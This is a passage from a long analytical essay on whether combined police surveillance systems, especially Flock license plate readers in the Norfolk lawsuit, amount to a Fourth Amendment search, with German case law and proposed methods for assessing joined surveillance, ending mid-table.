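A court can stop surveillance that a city council approved or never reviewed. In the United States, the main ground for doing so is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. If a court decides that a police practice is a search, officers generally need a warrant, which a judge will issue only if they show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If the practice is not a search, the Fourth Amendment allows police to use it on anyone without a reason.

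Since 1967 courts have asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police had followed a car with the help of a beeper, a simple radio transmitter. The Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy about their trips on public roads, because anyone could watch them go by. The justices left open whether other principles would apply if police could one day carry out "dragnet type" surveillance.

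### Adding up many observations

Mosaic theory is the view that many observations, each lawful, can together amount to a search. It applies Solove's point about aggregation to constitutional law. A federal appeals court in Washington adopted it in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police had spent 28 days using a GPS device to track the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine. The judges reasoned that a stranger might see one of his trips, but no stranger would see a month of them. A month of trips also reveals things that one trip can't, such as whether someone goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is having an affair.

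The same case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). The justices ruled for Jones on the narrower ground that police had trespassed by attaching the device to the car. But five of them, in two separate opinions, also objected to the tracking itself. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four that people do not expect police to record a car's every movement for a very long time, since until recently police could not. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was troubled even by short-term tracking, and listed trips it would expose, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic and a mosque.

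In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) a majority accepted that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The records contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day, and placed him near a series of robberies. The Court held that police had needed a warrant because such records reveal a person's family, political and religious ties, cost police almost nothing compared with following someone, and let police look back at the movements of people nobody suspected at the time. The majority called its decision narrow and said it did not question ordinary tools such as security cameras.

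In each of these cases, the judges built the mosaic by adding up days of data from a single tool, either GPS data or phone records. They did not have to decide what happens when police combine a few days of one kind of data with a few days of another, which a real-time crime center makes easy.

The closest precedent for a camera network is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), from the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, whose territory includes Maryland. Baltimore had hired a contractor whose planes photographed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. People and cars appeared as blurred dots, and the contractor's servers kept the images for 45 days. The city had stopped the flights before the court ruled but still held some of the images. A closely divided court decided that looking at them without a warrant was unconstitutional.

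Baltimore's planes could not capture images at night or in bad weather, and the images showed people only as unidentified dots. The majority answered that most people start and end the day at home, so police could work out who a dot was, with help from plate readers, security cameras and their own files. The judges therefore considered other sources, but only to decide how much the planes revealed.

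### Kerr's objection

The law professor Orin Kerr set out the main case against the theory in a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. Courts have traditionally judged each police act separately. If an officer follows a car, looks through its window and opens the trunk, courts decide whether each act was a search. The officer can usually know beforehand whether an act will count as one. Under mosaic theory, an act that was lawful on Monday may turn out a month later to have been part of a search, with no identifiable day on which it became one.

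Kerr asked how long the surveillance has to last, which methods count, whether courts should add up observations made by different methods, and which evidence a judge should throw out once the mosaic is complete. He doubted that courts could answer these questions consistently and urged them to keep to the step-by-step approach.

*Carpenter* partly answered the question about time. The majority held that obtaining seven days of phone tower records was a search, but didn't say whether fewer days would be. Judges apply vague limits elsewhere, for instance when they decide whether police kept a driver waiting too long at the roadside, so vagueness alone is a weak reason not to set one here. Kerr's question about different methods is harder because courts lack a principle for deciding which methods belong together, and a numerical limit wouldn't provide one. The lawsuit over Norfolk's plate readers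 raised the same question fourteen years after Kerr did.

### The Norfolk ruling

Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran, and Crystal Arrington, whose visit to her father was described earlier, sued Norfolk in 2024. Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city on January 27, 2026 (*Opinion and Order*, 2026). A year earlier he had refused to dismiss the case, because the complaint plausibly described dragnet surveillance. By 2026 both sides had analyzed the actual data, and he concluded from it that the drivers could not prove their claim.

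Davis counted 176 plate readers, one more than the drivers' lawyers count as active. They form only 75 clusters, because up to four can stand at one intersection, and the city covers 66 square miles and has about 1,700 miles of road. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the readers photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Counting only photographs in which the software read the complete plate, they photographed each car two to three times a day on average. Both cars were among the 5% that the readers photographed most often.

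Davis treated collecting the photographs and searching them as separate questions. Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the collection, because the readers photograph them every time they pass. They could not challenge searches of the database, because no officer had looked up their plates outside the lawsuit and they had no reason to expect that one would. The city argued that this settled the matter, since photographs that nobody looks at reveal no one's movements. Davis thought the city would win if that was right, but he did not base his decision on it. He then considered what the stored photographs could reveal if someone searched them.

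He concluded that they reveal far too little. Carpenter's phone had produced 30 to 50 times as many location points a day. On days when the readers recorded a driver more than once, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart, and they seldom showed where a trip began or ended. Davis compared the system to laying a sheet of black paper, punched with 75 holes, over every aerial photograph of Baltimore. He accepted that police could sometimes reconstruct one route, or link a car to one church that stands near a reader, but he reasoned that a lawful fixed camera outside the church would show that too. In his reading, surveillance becomes a search only when it catalogs all or nearly all of someone's movements.

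The drivers had also argued that police can fill the gaps between plate reads with other information. Davis called this the jigsaw theory and rejected it. He reasoned that the more work police must do to fill the gaps, the less the plate readers can be said to track anyone. His examples of such work were watching a suspect's home, interviewing people, collecting doorbell footage and putting up a camera near a business. If those methods expose someone's private life, he reasoned, they are responsible for it. In Baltimore, by contrast, the planes had already recorded where each dot went, and police needed other sources mainly to identify the person it represented.

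Davis warned in the ruling that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point. He could not say exactly when, but for Norfolk his answer was "not today." He added in a footnote that if the city had a reader on one corner, another on the next and so on, the result might come closer to the GPS tracking in *Jones*, but he would not rule on a network that did not yet exist.

That restraint is normal for a judge, but it is poorly suited to how such networks grow. Norfolk added readers in small numbers and gained others when private owners shared theirs. No single addition would give anyone an obvious reason to return to court, and plaintiffs in a new lawsuit would have to start by measuring the network again.

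### The drivers' answer

Soyfer and Frommer argue in their appeal that Davis used the wrong measure. They read the Baltimore ruling as separating short-term tracking, which police could always do, from prolonged tracking that reveals a person's habits. Neither Baltimore's planes nor Carpenter's phone recorded everything, yet the courts found a search in both cases. On this view, judges should consider what the data can reveal, how cheaply police can get it, and whether it lets them look into the past, as the Supreme Court did in *Carpenter*.

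Soyfer and Frommer reply to the jigsaw reasoning that police in the earlier cases needed other evidence too. Phone towers placed Carpenter somewhere in an area of up to four square miles, and the government needed other evidence to link him to a particular shop. The Supreme Court held that the need for inference does not excuse a search. Soyfer and Frommer say plate readers differ from a doorbell clip or a stakeout because they record everyone all the time, and that without the readers, officers would not know which doorbell footage to ask for unless they were already following the suspect.

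They also argue that counting reads over 24 hours makes the system look sparse, because people drive for only about an hour a day. Suppose a commuter passes two readers 15 minutes apart in the morning and two more 15 minutes apart on the way home eight and a half hours later. The average time between sightings is three hours, or 15 minutes if the time the car was parked is left out. Carpenter's 101 points a day come to about 4.2 an hour. The city's own expert found 3.2 complete reads a day for Schmidt and 2.1 for Arrington, nearly all of which must fall within the hour or so that each spends driving. The expert also discarded about half the raw data because the plate was incomplete or missing, although Flock's software can search for a car by its appearance.

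The lawyers point out that if unsearched photographs harm no one, the government could also record every phone call in the country, as long as it got a warrant before listening to one.

Several groups support the plaintiffs with amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders to a case. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes one that stresses how plate readers feed interconnected databases with inconsistent retention periods. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* addresses combination most directly. It urges the court to treat the program as a search partly because the city has integrated it into a much broader set of surveillance tools. In the lower court, the federal government filed a statement supporting Norfolk.

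### Which argument holds up better?

The drivers are right that an average over the whole day hides how often plate readers catch a moving car. Schmidt's rate of about three reads per hour of driving is not far below the rate for Carpenter's phone, though Arrington's is only half of it. But the phone also recorded the other 23 hours, when its owner was at work, in a hospital or asleep somewhere else. Soyfer and Frommer answer that Arrington's phone would only have shown that she stayed in the area during her visit to her father, which the plate reads already implied. That is true when a driver parks and goes indoors, but when a driver parks and takes a train, the phone records a trip that the plate readers miss.

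Their simulation is weaker evidence than it seems. Their expert calculated that if a person regularly drives six different routes, police could reconstruct at least one of them with a probability of 99.4%, at least two with 94.4% and at least three with 77.9%. These figures are close to the 99%, 93% and 74% that would result if each route independently had a 55% chance of being reconstructed, the overall figure in the simulation. But a person's routes are not independent, because most of them start from the same home. Someone who lives beside a cluster of readers may have all six routes exposed, while someone in a thinly covered district may have none. The simulation itself found large differences between parts of the city. A reconstruction also covers only the stretch between the first and last readers on the route, and the most revealing parts of a trip are usually its two ends.

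Davis's reasoning about the jigsaw has a different weakness. It relies on police having to work to fill the gaps, but Norfolk's crime center exists to reduce that work, as when officers went from plate reads to video to find a suspect's house. If the test is how much work police must do, the answer depends on how well the systems are connected, and Davis examined only the plate readers.

Courts applying his rule would also reach the same result for every source. In the invented city, a judge reviewing the readers would say that the shop and apartment cameras fill the gaps, and a judge reviewing the shop cameras would say the same of the readers. Each system would pass, and no court would consider the 58% of trips that police can see with all three.

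The drivers' position also has a problem. Detectives combine everything they have, so if contributing to a deduction were enough to make something a search, one camera outside a church or an officer's notebook would count. Soyfer and Frommer avoid this by arguing that the readers make the deductions possible. That argument works when one system records everybody and the others fill in details, but not against a platform built from thousands of small private sources, none of which matters much alone. To call that a search, a court would have to group different methods together, and neither Davis nor the drivers' lawyers offer a principle for doing so.

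Even for a single kind of camera, the count depends on whether it covers one city or the whole region. Norfolk's readers recorded Arrington 324 times, but all the region's readers together recorded her at least 849 times, or about six times a day instead of two or three. She lives in neighboring Portsmouth, so much of her driving is outside Norfolk. For Schmidt, the regional figure was only about a tenth higher. Six a day is still far below 101, and Davis would probably have reached the same result. But his averages cover only Norfolk's readers, and an officer looking up Arrington would want data from the whole region.

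The Baltimore ruling binds lower courts in Virginia, and its treatment of gaps is the drivers' best argument. Norfolk's best answer is that the planes lost people overnight, when most of them were at home, while the license plate readers lose a car in the middle of its journey. The Fourth Circuit, which must now decide the case, had not ruled as of October 8, 2026, according to *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026).

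### Chatrie and the autumn rulings

While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police asked Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of it during a one-hour period. The Court held that obtaining this location history was a search, even though the phones' owners had shared it with Google.

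The hour at issue in *Chatrie* is much shorter than the 127 days in *Carpenter*, which makes it harder to argue that only a comprehensive record of someone's movements deserves protection. Norfolk can still argue that a phone, unlike a plate reader, goes into homes. Davis ruled five months before *Chatrie*, so the Fourth Circuit will be the first court to consider that decision in the Norfolk case. Other judges have already applied it to new situations. In August, a federal judge in Mississippi relied on it in ruling against tower dumps, in which police obtain records of every phone that used a cell tower.

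One of the first federal rulings to reach the opposite conclusion on plate readers came on October 1. In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with California plates, driven by Melisa Kyle. He looked it up in two plate reader databases, entering "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. The results showed more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over about a month. He questioned Kyle about her trips and then found a large quantity of methamphetamine in the car.

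Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence. She said the only basis for the lookup was the California plate. Hill wrote that plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts" over an extended period and use the record whenever convenient (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*). She also rejected the argument that drivers are in public view, since people carrying phones often are too.

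Hill acknowledged that plate reads are less precise and less complete than phone records. MacLean and Zwillinger, whose law firm advises technology companies, think a court could rule differently on a search that returned less history from fewer places. Hill also found that the deputy had dragged out the traffic stop, which gave her a separate reason to exclude the evidence. A higher court could therefore uphold her result without addressing plate readers.

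The number of sightings does not explain why she and Davis disagreed:

| Ruling | What police could search | Sightings a day | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | 127 days of phone tower records | About 101 | Yes |
| Baltimore, 2021 | 45 days of aerial images | Nearly continuous by day | Yes |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | 21 days of one city's plate reads | 2 to 3 | No |
| Oklahoma, October 2026 | A month of plate reads from several states | About 1.7 | Yes |

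Norfolk's readers would hold about 67 complete reads of Schmidt's car at any time, more than the deputy found for Kyle. But the deputy actually looked Kyle up, out of little more than curiosity. The judges also examined systems of different sizes. Davis considered one city's cameras, while Hill considered the result of a network search that covered cameras in several states, so she judged the network as the deputy had used it. That network contained only plate readers, and she did not have to decide how plate reads combine with other kinds of data.

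Most judges have sided with Davis. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) calls such lawsuits almost uniformly unsuccessful and notes that, the day after Hill's decision, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's readers. Tokson's *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) takes recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. Most decisions so far support Reason's account, though nearly all of the older ones predate *Chatrie*.

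In November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had asked him to exclude evidence from a plate reader search. Lewis held that each read is a snapshot of a car on a public road and that the system records drivers only when they pass a camera, according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. Hill had warned that as plate readers spread, they could become like a fleet of drones hovering over a city. Lewis replied that a court may not speculate about what Flock's system might do in the future.

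The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, will consider another kind of search in *United States v. Sturdivant*, the Cleveland robbery case mentioned earlier. Police had no plate to look up, so they searched everybody's records to find a suspect. That resembles a geofence warrant more than Kyle's case. The trial judge admitted the evidence, but the *Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio calls the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question." Crocker reports that in November, EFF and the ACLU asked the appeals court to require a warrant for such searches.

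Similar appeals are pending in the Fifth Circuit and in the Seventh, where the case concerns the Illinois state police's license plate readers. If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will be more likely to take one of the cases. Until then, whether an officer needs a warrant to look up a month of someone's driving may depend on which judge hears the case.

### How Germany's Constitutional Court treats joint analysis

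American judges must decide whether a practice is a search before they can consider whether it is justified. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court started from a different question when it ruled on February 16, 2023, on police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Both laws let police run automated analysis on data they already held, for example to prevent serious crimes. Hesse was using this power thousands of times a year through hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir software, while Hamburg had not yet used its version.

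The court held that joint analysis needs its own justification, even if police obtained every record lawfully, because it can intrude on people's rights separately from the original collection. German law gives people a right to decide how others use their personal data. Using a record again for its original purpose adds little to the first intrusion. But software that searches many files together can produce knowledge that none of them contained, including something close to a profile of a person. It can also draw in people who are in police files only because they were witnesses or reported a crime.

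The further the analysis can go, the stronger the justification must be. If a law allows police to combine almost any data by almost any method, they may use the power only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there are concrete signs of a threat. A legislature can set a lower threshold if it restricts the kinds and amounts of data or the methods of analysis. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg neither set the high threshold nor imposed such restrictions. The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, with limits on its use in the meantime.

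This approach avoids much of Kerr's problem. The judges treated the intrusion as a matter of degree and matched the conditions to it, so they did not have to find the day when lawful observation became a search. They also did not have to identify which of the combined sources was responsible. Davis's argument that other methods fill the gaps would have carried little weight, because the judges were reviewing how the sources fill each other's gaps. However, someone must still decide how intrusive an analysis is, and two legislatures could reach different answers for the same software. The judgment also concerned analysis of data that police already hold, so it does not settle every question about live private cameras or purchased records.

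German police continued to use such platforms after the ruling. Hesse rewrote its law with more detailed conditions in the summer of 2023, and its police kept hessenDATA. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 for its own Palantir-based system, VeRA. Baden-Württemberg followed in late 2025, months after its police had signed a contract with the company. The Society for Civil Rights, which had organized the 2023 case, has since challenged Bavaria's law as well. German police can therefore still combine their files, but a state parliament must first pass a law specifying which data they may combine and for what purpose. The Constitutional Court can review whether the law's conditions are strict enough.

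## How could a risk assessment count what a system does in combination?

Before a council, judge or parliament can set conditions for joined surveillance, someone has to estimate what the joined system can do. Reviewing every combination is impractical. Suppose a city uses eight systems: plate readers, private cameras, video analytics, face recognition, gunshot detectors, drones, police records and a data broker's files. They form 28 pairs, and 247 combinations when larger groups are included (2⁸ = 256, minus the eight single systems and the empty set). At Seattle's pace of about four reports a year, reviewing them all would take almost 62 years. A ninth system would raise the number of combinations to 502.

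Many of these combinations add little, but reviewers need a way to tell which ones matter. Several other fields deal with small effects that add up, and parts of their methods would work for surveillance.

### Cumulative effects in environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it, but it does not determine what they decide. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the White House, issued rules requiring agencies to consider cumulative impacts, meaning the project's effects added to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future projects, no matter who carries them out.

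Suppose four factories each warm a river by half a degree, and trout stop breeding once the river is 2.25 degrees warmer than normal. A fifth factory that would add another half degree looks as harmless as the others if officials study it alone. If they start by asking what affects the trout, they will find that the river is already 2 degrees warmer and that the fifth factory would stop the breeding.

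Assessors of surveillance could likewise start with a resident and ask how much of that person's month police can already reconstruct, no matter who owns the cameras. In Norfolk, they would have counted the city's 175 readers and the 43 that belong to other owners. But they could not add up the effects as they could add degrees of warming, because plate reads and addresses have no common unit, and joining them can reveal more than the two reveal separately. Biologists can also measure the temperature at which trout stop breeding, but there is no agreed limit on how much police may know about a person.

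Cumulative analysis has been losing its legal basis in the United States. The Council on Environmental Quality dropped its definition of cumulative impacts in 2020 and restored it in 2022, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In February 2025 the Council withdrew all its rules under the National Environmental Policy Act. It had issued them under a 1977 order by President Carter, and after President Trump revoked that order, the Council concluded that it might no longer have the power to bind other agencies. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final.

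In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what NEPA itself requires. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court held that the agency reviewing a proposed railway did not have to analyze separate projects, such as oil development and refining, over which it had no authority. Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, notes that agencies must still consider a project's own effects, including those that occur later or far away.

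The Interior Department ended its requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026 (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*). In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission announced that it would stop doing such analyses. Its chair, Laura Swett, called them a waste of time and money that the law did not require (Anchondo and Farah, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*, 2026). The House has passed a bill that would go further and forbid agencies to consider effects "in relation to separate existing or potential future projects" (U.S. Congress). President Trump signed a different permitting law on December 3, 2026 (CBS News, *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*, 2026).

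These changes are about legal authority and cost, and don't show that small effects fail to add up. As Waters points out, a pollutant can still be present after an analysis is dropped. An agency can quickly withdraw a duty that rests on an executive order or its own rules, so a city council that wants cumulative reviews of surveillance should write them into an ordinance.

### Privacy budgets

Statisticians have what environmental reviewers of surveillance would lack, a unit in which separate disclosures add up. It comes from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 and the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census. The publisher of a statistic adds random noise to it, so that any published result would be almost as likely if one person's records were missing. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) sets how close "almost" has to be. A method M is ε-differentially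 private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S].

Suppose a city publishes the number of cars that used a street in a given hour, with ε = 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, one driver's presence can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The noise needed to guarantee this would shift the count by about ten cars on average.

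If the city publishes ten such counts, each with fresh noise, a driver who appears in all of them has less protection than a driver who appears in one. The ratios multiply, and (e^0.1)¹⁰ = e^1.0, or about 2.7, so the ten values of ε add up to 1.0. This rule is called composition. The total is at most 1.0 for any driver, and at most 0.3 for a driver who appears in only three of the counts. A publisher can set a budget for ε in advance and stop publishing when it runs out. The limit holds no matter what other data someone has, which no approval of a camera or a database can guarantee. In the units of the burglary example, an ε of 1.0 allows at most 1.44 bits of information about a driver to be revealed, compared with 5.6 from the Oak Street camera.

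Police searches cannot meet this standard. If a plate reader recorded a car, a search returns its plate with a time and place. If no reader recorded it, the search cannot return that result. The ratio between the probabilities of that result in the two cases has no upper limit, so neither does ε. Adding enough noise to protect an innocent driver would also protect a kidnapper. Because detectives need exact answers, a city could use differential privacy for traffic statistics but not for these searches.

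Composition suggests a running total that police could keep. A platform could count the days of a person's movements that officers have looked up, from any source, so that five days of plate reads and five other days of camera video count as ten. Days are a natural unit because the Supreme Court used them in *Carpenter*. The count would be much cruder than ε, since a day with a clinic visit would count the same as a day of shopping. It would also create a list of everyone police are interested in, which the city would have to protect. No police platform is known to keep such a count.

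### Accidents in which every part works

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 meters above the ground. The legs had unfolded normally, and the software had responded to the signal as its programmers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find such problems before they cause an accident.

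Analysts using the method first agree which losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls whom and what information comes back to each controller. For every command, they consider what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or let it run too long or stop too soon. Finally, they work out how each mistake could happen.

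Suppose the loss is the arrest of an innocent person, and the command is an alert that goes out when a face match and a plate read agree. The alert is usually helpful, but in the earlier example with a million photographs, there was about a one in three chance that a lookalike had also driven past the crime scene. Tests of the face recognition software and the plate reader would not reveal this problem, because both would be working normally. One remedy is to require a third piece of evidence that depends on neither.

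The diagram also shows where nobody is checking. In Norfolk, no official opened the audit files for two years, so the feedback in them reached no one. In Braselton, the police chief who stalked his former girlfriend was at the top of the diagram, with nobody above him to check his conduct.

Engineers assessing a spacecraft have an easier task because a single organization is responsible for it and everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. Councils disagree on whether a license plate search for immigration enforcement is a loss or a success, and a diagram can't settle that disagreement. Some harms also occur when a surveillance system works as its buyers intended.

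### Research on interacting AI

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study a similar problem, what can go wrong when AI agents (programs that act with some independence) work together. They argue that the whole can behave badly even when every component behaves well, so analysts have to judge the effects at the level of the whole. They explore this through two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare. In the welfare scenario, a form of social scoring emerges from the agents' interaction. They say research on these risks is only beginning, and scenarios cannot show how likely an outcome is.

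Under one definition, behavior is emergent if nobody can deduce it from how the single components behave. Much of what a surveillance platform can do is predictable, as the coverage figures showed. The definition fits better when one language model searches police files, a second ranks the people it finds, and a third drafts the warrant request. An error or bias could then grow at each step in ways that tests of the separate models would miss. Writing scenarios is a reasonable way to look for such effects when nobody can calculate them.

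*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the EU AI Act's test for systemic risk can miss small models built deeply into important institutions. Systemic risk is a term from finance for the danger that one failure spreads through a whole system. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Plate-reading software takes far less computation to train.

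They distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk: one widely used model, several models that fail together, models built into large platforms, and models built into institutions such as law enforcement. They also propose four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can spread unpredictably. A city could use these criteria to decide which findings need attention first. For example, officials can correct a wrong sharing setting in a minute, but they cannot take back a year of leaked plate reads. The criteria do not produce a measurement, though, so two officials could rank the same findings differently.

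### Germany's overall surveillance account

In a 2010 ruling on phone and internet records, Germany's Constitutional Court required parliament to consider existing collection before ordering more mass collection. Lawyers call this exercise an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, an overall surveillance account. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, which published a handbook on the idea in 2016, holds that officials must judge surveillance measures as a whole and in combination (epicenter.works, 2020). Pohle (2019) objects in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt ÜGR* that the term promises more than it can deliver.

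In 2024 the German government commissioned the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law to produce such an account. The institute's *Periodic Surveillance Barometer for Germany* had described the idea as the first of its kind in the world. According to heise online's *Monitoring*, the researchers found 3,228 surveillance powers and variants in federal and state law. They scored each one on nine criteria, including how secret it is and whether it affects bystanders, and considered safeguards such as independent oversight. A formula combined the scores and safeguards into a value for each power. Most values fell in the middle range.

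The researchers could not find out how often authorities use their surveillance powers. The intelligence services cited secrecy and supplied no figures. Police computer systems often don't record the legal basis for a measure, although Saarland has required officers to enter it since 2021. The Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that reliable statistics on surveillance measures are currently impossible to obtain. When the account came out in 2025, the new government's coalition agreement contained no plan to continue the account.

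A single value for each power also captures little of what police learn by using two powers together. If a plate reader law and a phone records law each had a score, the sum would be the same whether or not police could match the two sets of records. The total is also misleading because it rises with the number of powers. Bavaria has an unusually large number of relevant powers, but the researchers thought the number was a poor measure of how intrusive they are, because Bavaria often attaches strict conditions.

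*Testing the Waters of Private Data Pools* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by five members of the research team, argues that an account should focus on access, because police learn nothing from stored records until someone looks at them. It also argues that the account should include data that companies keep for their own purposes, often for years. An American city that followed this advice would count searches as well as cameras, and would include the license plate readers at Home Depot and a data broker's files.

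### A procedure for cities

A city could draw on each of these methods to assess a platform in six steps. Officials have tried some of the steps, but no city is known to have carried out all six together.

City staff would first list every source that police can search, including those that belong to others, and record each one's owner, retention period and linking keys. A table of eight systems and six keys (plate, face, name, address, phone number, and place with time) has 48 cells. A ninth system would add six cells to the table but 255 possible combinations of systems. Staff can work from the keys because two systems can be matched only through a shared key or a third system that holds a key from each. They should mark free text, such as witness statements, as holding all six keys. Seattle already reviews its surveillance technologies one by one, but listing their keys in a single table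 would be new.

The next step is to list the questions that users could answer with the joined system but not with any single part. Staff could write down what different users might ask, such as a detective, an officer stalking a former partner, a federal agent and a thief who has stolen a password. The council could then decide which questions police may ask, and on what conditions. A council member who cannot judge a function named Convoy Analysis can still decide whether police should be able to list everyone who visited a certain house. German state parliaments do something similar when they specify which data police may combine and for what purpose, but having a council vote on a list of questions is only a proposal.

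Staff would then measure the gain with test searches. Suppose 200 volunteers agree to keep a diary for two weeks and let police look them up. One analyst receives a volunteer's plate number and tries to find out where that person spent Tuesday evening, using only the existing sources. A second analyst does the same with the new source added. Staff compare both answers with the diary and record how long each search took. Some volunteers should leave their cars out of town on the test day, so that the correct answer is "not found" and staff can see how often analysts name a wrong place instead. At 20 minutes a search, the 400 searches would take about 133 hours, or just over three weeks' work for one analyst.

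Volunteers are not typical residents, and people hiding from a violent partner are unlikely to sign up. Small samples also miss rare harms. If the analysts traced none of the 200 volunteers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 3,000 of the invented city's 200,000 car owners. Other people would appear in the footage too, so analysts should search only for the volunteers and delete what they find. Andrew Wheeler's reconstruction of Crystal Arrington's movements for the Norfolk lawsuit was a similar exercise, but Arrington had chosen to sue, and the reconstruction tested only one kind of system. Testing a whole platform on volunteers is still only a proposal.

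The city would also need triggers that reopen the review. These could include a new linking key, a new search function, a new group of users, a longer retention period or a merger between vendors. The city should measure growth from the last full review. Suppose a city with 175 readers must review the system again after 10% growth, and police add five readers at a time. No single batch reaches 10%, but the fourth brings total growth to 20 readers, or 11%. Federal agencies already have some triggers, but one for gradual growth in local police systems would be new.

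One named official should be responsible for the combined system and have the power to disconnect a source. The official should not report to the police chief, who may be misusing the system. Seattle's inspector general has shown that a single office can review several systems together, but an inspector who can only recommend a disconnection has less influence than an official who can order one.

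The last step is to set limits in the platform itself. The city can apply one retention period to every copy of a record, including downloads. Norfolk does not do this. The city can also restrict searches by purpose. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2016) ruled that police may normally reuse data beyond the original investigation only if the same authority uses it for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. A platform could apply part of this rule automatically, for example by blocking an officer who is investigating a protest from viewing school traffic footage. Someone would still have to check the reasons officers give for their searches, as with Flock's word filter.

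Separating the linking keys is a stronger limit. The city could store each plate as a code calculated from the plate and a secret number held by an outside office, such as a court clerk's. A code calculated from the plate alone would offer little protection, because a plate with seven letters or digits has at most 36⁷, or about 78 billion, possible values, and a computer could calculate the code for every one within minutes. To search for a car, an officer would send the plate and a case number to the office and get back the code. If the office changed the secret number daily, police could not connect Monday's reads with Tuesday's without asking. Hot lists would still work, because the office could convert the wanted plates every morning.

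The photographs also show the plate, so the system would have to encrypt them. The office would also have to answer at night. Traffic researchers have used temporary plate codes, as described earlier, but for a police network the idea is still a proposal.

### The invented city adds doorbells

In the invented city, plate readers, shop cameras and apartment cameras together catch 58% of car trips, and police can look up car owners in the registration file. If police add a feed from home doorbells that catches 15% of trips, independently of the others, the share of trips that no camera catches falls from 42% to 0.42 × 0.85 = 35.7%, and coverage rises from 58% to about 64%. A planner who looked only at coverage might call this a small change.

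The inventory shows two larger effects of combining the systems. Doorbell cameras connect cars and faces to the front doors of particular houses, which roadside plate readers cannot do. Doorbell videos are also kept longer. If police keep plate reads for 30 days and doorbell videos for 60, software that reads plates in the videos would double how far back officers can trace some cars.

Suppose that in the test searches, analysts find where 24 of the 200 volunteers spent the evening when they use the old sources, and 70 when the doorbells are added. That would be a rise from 12% to 35%, although the doorbells added only six percentage points of coverage. The margin of error for the second figure is about 7 percentage points, so the rise could not plausibly be due to chance. If wrong answers also rose from 6 to 14, staff would look for the cause, such as analysts mistaking a neighbor's guest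 for the volunteer.

The city could still accept the feed with limits. Police could see doorbell video from one street for the hours around a reported crime, the platform could be set not to read license plates in it, and copies could be deleted after 30 days. Listing a house's visitors could require a warrant. The drawback is that detectives would have to make their case to a judge before getting a list of visitors, which can help identify a drug dealer's customers or suppliers.

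### The invented city adds a data broker

A year later, police subscribe to a data broker. Coverage stays at 64%, because the broker has no cameras. The table shows how the answers to five questions would change at each stage:

| What police could ask | Cameras and registration file | With doorbells | With doorbells and broker |
|---|---|---|---|
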